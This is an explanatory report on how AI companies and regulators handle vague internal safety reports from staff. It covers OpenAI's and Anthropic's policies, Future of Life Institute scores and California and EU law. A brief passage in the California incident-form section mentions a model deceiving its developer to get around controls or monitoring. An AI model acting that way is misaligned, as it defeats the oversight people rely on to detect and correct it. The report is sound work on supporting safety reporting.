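# How to triage vague safety concerns raised by AI lab staff

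## What a vague safety concern is and how a reporting channel handles it

AI companies give their staff reporting channels, which are formal ways to report a safety problem, such as a hotline, a web form or a named compliance officer. The intake team receives the reports and makes the first decision on each one, which is called triage. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international guideline that ISO reviewed in 2026 and left in force, defines triage as assessing the initial report to categorise it, take preliminary measures, set a priority and assign the case. Triage is fairly simple when the reporter states what happened, to which system, and when. It is harder when the concern is vague, meaning that it alleges a safety problem but lacks a fact the intake team needs to start checking, such as the system, the supplier, the location or the date.

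The following message is invented. An employee sends it through an AI company's anonymous web form:

> They stopped a safety test on the next model before it finished and recorded it as a pass. Somebody should look into this.

Insiders do make complaints of this general kind. *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), includes the finding that safety evaluations for flagship models shrank from months to days. AIWI, a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, took this from public reporting and did not ask the companies to confirm it.

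The invented report makes a serious allegation but doesn't name a model, test, contractor, site or date. A company may have several models in preparation, so without the model's name the intake team wouldn't know which logs to pull. Outside contractors may run some of the tests, and without the contractor's name the team could only ask all of them, which would warn the one with something to hide. Without a site or a date, the team wouldn't know which records to search. Delay makes this worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which takes safety reports from nuclear workers, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* that old issues are hard to check because documents become difficult to retrieve and people forget the circumstances.

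Suppose the company is preparing two models and runs forty safety tests on each, and an engineer needs half a day to check one test properly. Checking every test the report might refer to would take forty working days. If the report named the model, the work would take twenty days, and if it also named the test, half a day. If the logs hold both the planned and the actual length of every run, a script could find the short ones in an afternoon, though it would miss a test whose plan somebody had edited afterwards. So how vague a report is depends partly on the company's own records. At a firm with one model and one testing contractor, the same two sentences might be enough to start checking.

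### Vague, anonymous and weakly supported reports

A report is vague when it lacks a fact needed to start checking. It is anonymous when the reporter has not said who they are. It is weakly supported when it rests on little evidence, such as a single overheard remark. Any of these can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one defect. An engineer might sign the message above with a full name and still not know which model it concerned. Another might write anonymously and give the model, the test and the hour the run stopped. A third might give all of those details but have only one colleague's word for them.

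Professional investigators judge whether a complaint is vague separately from whether it is important or credible. Under the Conference of International Investigators' *Uniform Principles and Guidelines for Investigations* (2009), which investigation offices at international organisations use, an office must accept every complaint, including anonymous ones. Only then does it judge the complaint's credibility, materiality (whether it matters enough) and verifiability. Vagueness mainly affects verifiability. A checklist in the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center's *How to Respond to a Complaint* likewise has separate questions on whether the information is detailed enough to evaluate, significant, plausible, and supported by other information or documents, and on whether the complainant is credible. The Center also advises investigators not to worry much about credibility at the start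 unless there is an obvious reason for doubt, since many useful reports come from anonymous informants or from people with a personal interest, such as dismissed employees. These sources deal with fraud and corruption, but the same distinctions apply to safety concerns.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The intake team needs to question the reporter when a report is vague, and to find evidence elsewhere when it is weakly supported. Anonymity needs no remedy in itself, but it can make a vague report impossible to clarify if the team can't write back. Anonymous two-way messaging lets the team and the reporter exchange messages without revealing who the reporter is, which solves that problem as long as the reporter logs in again. ISO also distinguishes anonymous reporting from confidential reporting, where the reporter is much easier to question because the recipient knows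 their name but keeps it from others.

### Broken rules, dangerous systems and disagreements

Reporters also make different kinds of claims. They may claim that somebody broke a rule, that a system is dangerous whether or not anybody broke a rule, or that a decision was wrong. The invented report could fit any of these. An employee may have falsified a record. Even if nobody did, the model may have a dangerous ability that the missing half of the test would have revealed. Or the person in charge may have stopped the run because the result was already clear, which the test plan allowed, and the reporter thinks that was a poor decision.

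The difference can decide who handles the case. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has one route for misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's policies on safe testing, and another for AI safety concerns, which include failures to comply with its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. A misconduct report with a credible allegation goes to investigators, who gather documents and interview people. For a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Which route fits the invented report depends on whether somebody cut the test short on purpose and against policy, which the report leaves out.

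OpenAI tells staff that disagreeing with a decision does not by itself mean something has gone wrong, provided the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) similarly sends technical questions from NRC staff to separate processes, including one for differing professional opinions. Otherwise, it defines an allegation broadly, as any assertion of impropriety or inadequacy in regulated activities that nobody has yet established as valid, whether or not it involves a violation. A complaint that workers at a plant are afraid to raise safety issues counts, even though no regulation covers it and the NRC cannot issue a notice of violation. This broad definition seems the better model for vague reports. The manager who made a decision has an interest in calling a complaint about it a mere disagreement, which is easier to do when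 the complaint contains little detail.

### Why reports from AI labs tend to be vague

Some reporters leave out details through carelessness, but many have reasons to, most obviously that details can identify them. If only four employees watched a test, naming the test and the hour narrows the possible reporters to four. According to its 2016 Allegation Manual, the NRC does not publish even the number of allegations about most nuclear materials licence holders, because their workforces are so small that a count might expose the reporter. OpenAI promises that it cannot access the metadata that would reveal who used its anonymous line, but what a reporter writes can still identify them. AIWI also lists a case in which OpenAI reportedly built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. The tool was for tracing leaks, not internal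 safety reports, but employees may not want to rely on that difference when deciding how much to write.

Other reporters leave facts out because they never had them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI develops projects under "tenting", which restricts information to staff admitted to a project and separates teams' code, data and even conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*, citing the Financial Times, reports that when OpenAI was building its o1 model, only colleagues with clearance could discuss it with the people working on it. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, also described heavy secrecy. Most of this evidence concerns one company, but in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*,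 a 2025 podcast interview with AIWI's founder Karl Koch, host Nathan Labenz recalled Anthropic's chief executive describing a need-to-know rule for key matters there too. Koch added that outside evaluators and suppliers may also notice something worrying without seeing the whole picture, and that it was unclear whether evaluators may use the companies' internal channels. For example, a contractor's employee who saw a run end early might not know which model it was for.

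Secrecy rules can make staff leave out details they do know. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that insiders complained in July 2024 that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require permission before staff could raise concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such disclosures, and it published its policy on raising concerns a few months later. The dispute was about regulators, so it is only indirect evidence about internal reports. Still, someone who is unsure whether they may share a project's code name outside the project team will probably omit it from a form that the compliance department reads.

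The last reason, which is specific to AI safety, is that many concerns are forecasts. A researcher may believe that a planned model will be able to help with cyberattacks, or that the monitoring will fail once many more people use the system. These events have not happened, so the researcher cannot give a date or place. ISO's definition of wrongdoing covers harm that may lie in the future, but a form with a box for "date of incident" does not allow for it. Insiders can also find forecasts hard to judge. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that roughly half of the insiders who answered AIWI's survey had low confidence in their ability to assess risks, and that some feared turning a minor issue into a crisis. AIWI had recruited many of them through its own network and was still collecting answers, so the figure is rough. For a forecast, the useful question is what the reporter has seen that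 makes them expect the event.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common vague reports are. AIWI compared six developers for *AI Companies*, its campaign for open whistleblowing policies, and found that none published figures on the reports they received or their outcomes. There are good reasons to expect many vague reports, and to expect some staff to say nothing at all.

### The stages of a case

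A case has up to six stages: receipt, acknowledgement, triage, inquiry, outcome and feedback. Guidelines divide the sequence differently (ISO's has four steps), but the order hardly varies.

The intake team first records the report. The NRC has no threshold for accepting a concern that fits its definition of an allegation, so it never refuses one for being vague. The team then acknowledges the report, which is its first chance to ask for missing details. The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center recommends replying promptly and asking for more information, if possible after some quick research to confirm the basic facts, because seeing this effort encourages the reporter to keep cooperating. NRC staff who take a call try to get as much detail as they can. If the caller won't leave contact details but their number shows on the display, staff tell them so and ask whether they may use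 it if public safety requires more information.

The next step is triage. At the NRC, a board of at least three people decides how significant each allegation is for safety and what to do about it. The NRC trains its staff to focus on the safety content of a report, not the reporter's supposed motives or emotional state. This matters more for vague reports, which give staff less content to focus on.

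If the case goes forward, investigators gather evidence for and against the claim and then make a finding. A claim is substantiated if they find it true in whole or in part, and the Conference of International Investigators sets the standard of proof at more probable than not. If the evidence falls short, the office documents that, closes the case and tells the relevant parties. A flow chart in *Key features of the Uniform Principles and Guidelines for Investigations* (Pillay, 2025) has separate branches for sufficient and insufficient information. The last step is feedback to the reporter, which sometimes reopens the case because a reporter who hears what the team checked can point out that it checked the wrong thing.

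### Four choices and two errors

At triage, the intake team has four choices. It can investigate, which for the invented report means going through the test records of every model near release. It can send the reporter a clarification request for a missing fact. A careful request allows for the possibility that the reporter left the fact out to avoid being identified. Answering "was it this month or earlier?" reveals less about the reporter than answering "which run was it?" The team can also hold the report without investigating it, keeping it searchable so that somebody can match it with later ones. If a second message arrives in six weeks about a contractor whose tests always seem to finish early, the two together may justify an investigation that neither justified alone. Or the team can close the report without an investigation, which is called a no-action closure.

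A team can combine these choices, for example by asking a question and holding the report while it waits for an answer. It can also take an easy preliminary measure whichever way it is leaning, such as stopping the automatic deletion of test logs. Holding a report differs from closing it because somebody will look at it again, which in practice depends on the search tools and on timing. If the company releases the model in two weeks, holding a report for three months has much the same effect as closing it.

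The team can make the mistake of closing a true report, in which case the problem continues and the company loses its warning. It can also spend scarce time on an empty report, one with no real problem behind it, while other reports wait. An empty report can be honest; for example, the reporter may have seen a test end early without knowing that the plan allowed it. A failure to substantiate a claim does not show that the report was empty, because the claim may be true but have too few details to confirm.

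The errors also differ in how visible they are. Hours spent on an empty report appear in the case file, where a manager can add them up. When the team closes a true report, the mistake usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong or the reporter goes elsewhere. In 2007, for example, the NRC received allegations about inattentive security officers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The agency later had to review its handling of them several times, and its inspector general also investigated. Among other changes, the NRC then issued new guidance on contacting people who make allegations, assessing plant operators' answers, and responding when a reporter objects after closure.

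## What AI companies' written policies say about vague reports

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading AI developers that publish a policy on how they handle concerns from their own staff. OpenAI published its first in October 2024 and a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic followed in December 2025 and revised its policy two months later. In its policy, OpenAI warns staff that it might not be able to investigate a vague report. Anthropic now promises to investigate the reports it receives, but it has a narrower idea of what counts as a report.

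### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI describes seven steps for handling misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, then checks for conflicts of interest and routes the report to the right team. If the report contains a credible allegation that somebody broke the law or a company policy, investigators take the lead, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. OpenAI addresses vagueness at this step, before any fact-finding: "If a report is too vague, we might not be able to investigate further." If the case goes ahead, the investigator establishes the facts and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days of the first report, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as harassment or retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation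 closes.

OpenAI doesn't define "too vague", name the person who decides, or commit the team to asking a question before giving up. It also doesn't mention keeping the report to compare with later ones. The word "further" suggests that somebody takes a first look, but OpenAI sets no minimum for that look. In the invented case of the safety test that stopped early, it would take an afternoon to search the logs for short runs with a script, but the policy doesn't require anyone to do it.

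In the policy's confidentiality section, OpenAI says that it may use its anonymous Integrity Line to ask a reporter for more information or a meeting, and that the reporter may refuse. That section and the passage on vague reports don't refer to each other. A careful intake team would read them together and call a report too vague only after a question had gone unanswered. But the policy would also allow a team to close the invented report on the day it arrived.

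OpenAI also asks staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to report it anyway, because early reports help it deal with problems before they grow. But it doesn't list what a report should contain, so staff learn that a report can fail because it is vague but not which facts would prevent that. A short list (model, test, date, who else saw the problem, how the reporter knows) would probably prevent some vague reports with almost no effort.

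The invented report could equally be handled on the track for AI safety concerns, since a test that ended early might reflect a gap in the testing process rather than misconduct. On that track, Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. They may conclude that the right people were involved and take no further action, or they may refer the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The reviewers must first know which decision to examine, and the invented report fits any of eighty tests. Vagueness can therefore still be an obstacle, although OpenAI's policy has no rule for this track about reports that are too vague. The track suits forecasts better, because reviewers can find out who is responsible for the matter and what those people know without the date of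 an incident.

Which track a report takes also affects how long the reporter waits. OpenAI lists its two deadlines only under misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises that Compliance will follow up and tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but it sets no deadline. If a report doesn't say whether anyone acted on purpose, Compliance can choose between the misconduct track, which has deadlines and formal fact-finding, and the safety track, which has neither. Even the 30-day update would come too late if the company plans to release the model in two weeks.

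The check for conflicts of interest also appears only in the misconduct track. This is a particular weakness for vague reports, because the people who ran the tests are the experts best placed to work out which test the reporter means, and one of them may have stopped that test.

OpenAI asks contractors and other members of its extended workforce to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. It expects the employer to pass the report on "as appropriate". If the short test took place at a testing contractor, the report might first go to managers whose contract depends on the tests. They might also pass on a summary, which is likely to leave out details.

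The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy was three pages long, with no deadlines and no sentence on vagueness. Under it, OpenAI offered feedback only to people who gave their name and contact details, and only case by case, so anonymous reporters had no assurance of hearing back. OpenAI also asked staff not to carry out their own review or investigation, because doing so might compromise the company's. A reporter who followed this request could hardly look up the name of the model. The main text of the 2026 policy no longer contains the request, which should help.

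In 2024 OpenAI forbade its personnel to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. Unfortunately, the main text of the 2026 policy also omits this ban. It relies instead on the promise about metadata, which doesn't cover what a reporter's answers to clarification requests might reveal.

### Anthropic's change from whether to how much

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework. Internal policies cover breaches of law and other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December 2025 version. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the officer's own behaviour.

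Under that version, the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a report needed an investigation. The same officer is responsible for implementing the RSP, so the person in charge of compliance judged whether an allegation of noncompliance was worth pursuing. A detailed allegation is awkward to dismiss because the reporter can point to the test and ask what happened. The officer would have found it much easier to decide that the two-sentence invented report needed no investigation.

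Anthropic (2026) released a revised policy to its staff in February and posted it publicly on 24 March. Anthropic now promises to investigate reports promptly and fits the scale of the inquiry to the nature and severity of the concern. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It repeats the promise of prompt investigation and gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

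The officer therefore no longer decides whether to investigate, only how much. Read literally, the promise rules out closing a report without any action, which makes it stronger than OpenAI's wording. But a few minutes with a test log could satisfy it, and a vague report is likely to get a small inquiry. Severity is also hard to judge when facts are missing. The invented report alleges a false record of a safety test, so if the intake team goes by the allegation, the concern is severe and deserves a serious search. If the team goes only by what the report establishes, it has almost nothing to judge by. Going by the allegation seems better for an initial inquiry, because the alternative would penalise reporters for lacking facts they may never have had access to.

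The February revision of Anthropic's policy added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations, but these conversations don't count as reports. They can still help someone with a half-formed worry. An employee could ask whether the plan allows a test to stop early, and learn either that it does or that the matter deserves a formal report. But people with the vaguest concerns are the most likely to start with a conversation, where the promise to investigate doesn't apply. If the person they talk to wrongly reassures them, there may be no record for anyone to find later. An intake team could reduce this risk by asking directly, at the end of every such conversation, whether the employee wants to make a report.

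Formal reports are better documented. Anthropic commits to documenting each report and its findings, and to updating the board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, whether substantiated or not. These updates can help directors notice wrongly closed reports. For example, directors who see three unsubstantiated reports about the same contractor in a year can ask why, provided the updates are detailed enough to show that it is the same contractor. But near a release, a quarterly update may come too late, and Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly only when it has substantiated a report and the matter involves a material safety risk. OpenAI makes a looser commitment, saying that it may notify the board's audit committee of a misconduct report, depending on how serious the allegations are.

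Because the policy covers only the RSP, a missing fact can also leave it unclear whether a concern is in scope. Under the RSP, Anthropic publishes risk reports on its publicly deployed models and on internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. An employee who learns of a false test record but doesn't know which model was tested can't tell whether the record undermines one of these reports or concerns a model they don't cover. Access to the reports can help staff be more specific. Anthropic shares the final, unredacted versions with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted versions with all staff who hold regular clearance. An employee who saw a test stop early, and reads in a report that it ran to completion, can cite the passage.

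### Asking for details and ruling some out

Anthropic asks people making reports to give names, dates and places, but to leave out sensitive code and protected technical details. Both requests are reasonable, because investigators need somewhere to start, and a company that handles anonymous reports through an outside supplier has good reason to keep the details of, for example, a biological weapons test off that supplier's servers. But in AI development the identifying fact is often a technical one. For the invented report, investigators would most need to know which model and which test were involved, and a cautious employee may suspect that both are protected. An employee who followed both requests strictly might name the building, the day and the colleague, but leave out the test.

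When only four people watched the test, the facts that Anthropic does want are also the ones most likely to identify the reporter. An anonymous reporter therefore has reason to omit the technical details to follow the instructions, and the other facts to avoid being identified, so a vague message may come from someone who has read the instructions carefully.

Anonymous two-way messaging solves part of this. The reply travels through the same system as the original report, so the reporter still can't paste in protected material. The intake team can work around this by asking for a pointer that means nothing to an outsider, such as the number of a log entry. It can also ask yes-or-no questions that don't require the reporter to write down anything technical, such as whether a contractor ran the test, whether it took place in the first half of the month, or whether it involved the larger of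 the two models. Seven well-chosen questions can in principle identify one test out of eighty, since seven yes-or-no answers distinguish 128 possibilities.

Messaging is much less useful for protecting anonymity. By the seventh answer, the reporter has identified the test as surely as by naming it, and anyone who knows who watched that test can list the same four people. Messaging does let the reporter control the pace. They can see what the team wants to know, stop when the next answer would reveal too much, and judge from the earlier questions whether the team is acting in good faith. The exchange may also take a week or two if the reporter logs in only every few days. If the reporter never knew a fact, messaging can't supply it, and the team needs to ask who else might know or what the reporter saw that could lead to a record.

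OpenAI's policy has no comparable instruction to leave things out of an internal report. But on the page announcing the January revision, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements forbid staff from revealing trade secrets except where they have a right to make protected disclosures. OpenAI also lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct. Both companies could remove much of the doubt by adding one sentence that tells staff they may always give the intake team the internal name of a model or test.

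### Companies that publish only fragments

Much of what outsiders know about the other companies comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct describes channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. In the survey, Google DeepMind answered that nothing had changed since the year before and skipped the other whistleblowing questions.

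Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff but publishes only a summary, in its code of conduct. It told the institute that it was developing further protocols for reports of catastrophic risk and of noncompliance with its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients might recognise which system a vague report concerns, but a complaint about a decision by one of those executives could go to that same executive.

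The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) records that xAI has a policy but kept it private, saying it applied only to xAI employees. Alibaba Cloud's parent has a code of ethics that directs staff to a compliance officer, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. The institute found no public policy for DeepSeek or Z.ai. Its summaries of all these documents mention no rule for incomplete reports, so people thinking of joining most AI developers, and perhaps current staff, can't find out in advance how a vague concern would be handled. Some companies seem to prefer keeping their policies private. The Information reports that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish them, one company, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

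In the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can open an investigation without management's approval, even into senior managers, and can bring in outside experts. All three also said they protect staff who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty, which matters to someone who has noticed only part of a problem. The institute didn't test these claims against actual cases.

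### Scores for policies

The Future of Life Institute also scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, using public documents and survey answers, and gives 0 where it has no information. Five items concern investigations: an impartial recipient, acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months, investigators with enough expertise and resources, and a right of appeal. The table gives the average scores for these five items published in November 2025 and in the institute's Summer 2026 index, alongside the overall averages.

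| Company | Investigation process, Nov 2025 | Investigation process, Summer 2026 | Overall, Nov 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
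| Mistral | not scored | 0 | not scored | 0.5 |

OpenAI's rise comes entirely from its new deadlines, each of which took an item from 0 to 10, while its score for an impartial recipient fell from 6 to 3. Anthropic gained mainly on the expertise and resources of its investigators and still scores 0 on both deadlines. (The 0 for xAI in 2026 looks like a slip, since its five items average slightly more than 1.)

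None of the five items measures when a company may decline to investigate, or whether it must first ask for missing facts. OpenAI therefore lost no points for its sentence on vague reports, and Anthropic got no direct credit for replacing the officer's discretion with a promise to investigate. The institute's scores of 6 and 3 don't show that OpenAI treats vague reports better.

The item closest to the problem of vague reports is anonymous two-way reporting, which belongs to a different group. In November 2025 the institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 each. In Summer 2026 it gave Anthropic 10 and the other three 0. OpenAI's 0 is hard to reconcile with its policy, which states plainly that the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with reporters while they stay anonymous. A 10 on this item would roughly close the gap between OpenAI's overall average and Anthropic's.

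In 2026, all nine companies scored 0 both for a policy on how long they keep reports and for a secure system for documenting them. A score of 0 may only mean that a company publishes nothing on the subject. Still, an employee who submits partial information, hoping it can later be combined with someone else's, has no published assurance from any of these companies that they will keep it.

### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI

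AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts, including the convenor of the ISO guideline on whistleblowing, and discussed its findings with the company's leadership. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares the January version with the 13 recommendations from that review. It finds that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical, and calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

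The three critical improvements are the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the deadlines. Transformer had criticised the earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Moving this work to Compliance eases that conflict, although AIWI finds it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives. AIWI presents the deadlines as a general commitment, without noting that OpenAI lists them only for misconduct. Its assessment also doesn't discuss the sentence on vague reports.

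Several gaps that AIWI identifies in OpenAI's policy affect vague reports. The policy describes no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. If the team closes a report as too vague, the reporter can send a better one but can't ask anyone else to review the decision. The requirement that OpenAI get a reporter's explicit consent before sharing identifying information appears only in the appendix for the European Union, so an employee in San Francisco who is deciding whether to answer a clarification request has less written protection than one in Dublin. AIWI also finds no commitment to some steps that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter. It calls its assessment preliminary and says OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down.

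### Practice

That last point applies to every policy here. AIWI says of Anthropic's policy that "policies are statements – not action", and a company can have a generous policy and a hostile workplace. OpenAI forbids retaliation, for example, yet in October 2026 three safety researchers it had fired accused it of punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. The company replied that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Conversely, a team with a bare policy may call back every reporter it can reach and spend days on a two-line message.

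The policies also change less often than the work around them. In July 2026 OpenAI still presented the January policy as current, although it had since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules. The new framework partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, the only framework the January policy names among its examples of safety concerns. An employee who suspects a breach of the new framework has to work out where the concern fits in the January policy, or leave that to Compliance.

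Figures on how companies handle vague reports would be more informative than further policy drafting. The useful ones would be how many such reports a company closed without an investigation, how often it asked a question before closing one, and how often it got an answer. In both rounds, the Future of Life Institute gave every company 0 for tracking how well its reporting system works. Anthropic has come closest to doing this. According to AIWI, Anthropic committed in its December 2025 policy to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews, and it has informally shared some information on use of its channel in a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

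## What the law requires when a report arrives

California and the European Union both regulate how AI companies treat safety reports from their staff. Neither sets a minimum level of detail for a report or requires a company to investigate every report in full, so a company may close a vague one without an investigation. In the EU, the company must tell the reporter why it closed the report. In California, a large developer must update the reporter every month and share the report with its officers and directors.

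### Whom California protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties, including running an anonymous reporting channel, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

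The act's whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of these incidents are events that have already done harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An engineer who runs safety tests would probably qualify, but a recruiter who overheard the engineer probably wouldn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors. Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, a more general whistleblower law, when they report violations of the act.

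If the hypothetical report about the stopped safety test arrived anonymously, the intake team couldn't tell whether a covered employee had sent it. The team could ask, but an honest answer would narrow down who the reporter was. It seems simplest to treat every safety report as if it came from a covered employee, which requires little more than a monthly message.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level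 help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The word "specific" describes the danger, so a report can qualify without naming the model. An employee who knows that the stopped test measured how much a model could help with biological weapons can point to a specific danger, even without knowing which of two models was being tested. Someone who knows only that it was "a safety test" would find it much harder to identify a specific danger.

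That person might have a stronger case under the second ground. Large frontier developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. If the framework required the test, recording an unfinished run as a pass could violate the act even if the model turned out to be safe. The reporter would still need reasonable cause for the belief, which depends on what they saw or heard. Asking "how do you know?" gives the intake team a lead to follow and a record of the reporter's grounds in case of a later dispute.

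The act protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. This list doesn't include the company's anonymous channel, so reports made through it may not be protected. A company could remove this doubt by making sure the people who read anonymous reports fit one of these descriptions.

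If an employee shows that retaliation more likely than not contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or once a year in writing. Luskin (2025) credits the act for this in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, despite her wider criticism.

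### What a company in California owes the reporter

The anonymous channel has a lower standard of belief. A covered employee may use it if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a danger or violation of the kinds above. Someone with a vague worry may therefore have a right to use the channel and receive updates even if they don't meet the stricter test for protection from retaliation.

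The company must update the reporter monthly on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. The act makes no exception for vague reports. But it sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, doesn't define "investigation", and doesn't require reasons for closing a case. A company could apparently comply by telling the author of the invented report a month later that it had closed the case and done nothing.

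The monthly updates may still help the intake team. To send them to an anonymous reporter, a company needs a system that can deliver them, and the team can use each update to ask for the missing fact.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This includes reports that it closed without action. If a reporter accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. But in the invented report, the reporter wrote only that "they" stopped the test, so the company wouldn't know to leave out an officer who was involved. The intake team should therefore ask whether anyone senior was involved before it circulates the report.

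These duties are enforced more weakly than others in the act. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own safety framework, but these penalties don't cover missed updates to a reporter. An employee can sue over those, and the court may award attorney's fees. An anonymous reporter would presumably have to reveal their identity to sue.

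### California's form for critical safety incidents

Staff can also report outside the company. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for submitting these incident reports confidentially. California law requires the reporting form to ask for four facts, and the invented report includes only one.

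| Fact the form must ask for | What the invented report gives |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Nothing |
| Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | Nothing, and a stopped test probably doesn't qualify |
| A short and plain statement of what happened | Two sentences that meet this requirement |
| Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model | Unclear, although "the next model" suggests an unreleased one |

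The second row is the largest obstacle, because almost every kind of critical safety incident requires actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A falsified test record might hide such a model, but the falsification isn't itself a critical safety incident.

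The four facts also don't include the model, the contractor or the site, which the company's own team would need most. A report could meet the state's minimum and still leave that team searching several models. The list makes more sense for developers, who usually know which of their models an incident involved.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. They may amend a report later, so they needn't wait until they have every detail. But the act doesn't define discovery, so holding a vague message from an employee carries a legal risk as well as a safety risk. Suppose an employee writes that "a model got round the monitoring", and the intake team holds the message for two months until a second report names the model. The state could argue that the company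 discovered the incident when the first message arrived, and therefore missed the deadline.

The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers. It may review reports from the public but doesn't have to. The act also doesn't require it to reply to members of the public, so an employee who sends a vague report through the public form might never hear back.

### Deadlines and follow-up in the EU

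The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, applies far beyond AI. Member states must require companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal channels for reporting breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and data protection. Koivula and Koch note in a guide for potential whistleblowers that every member state had passed laws to implement the Directive by July 2025, but the European Commission had found shortcomings in several of them.

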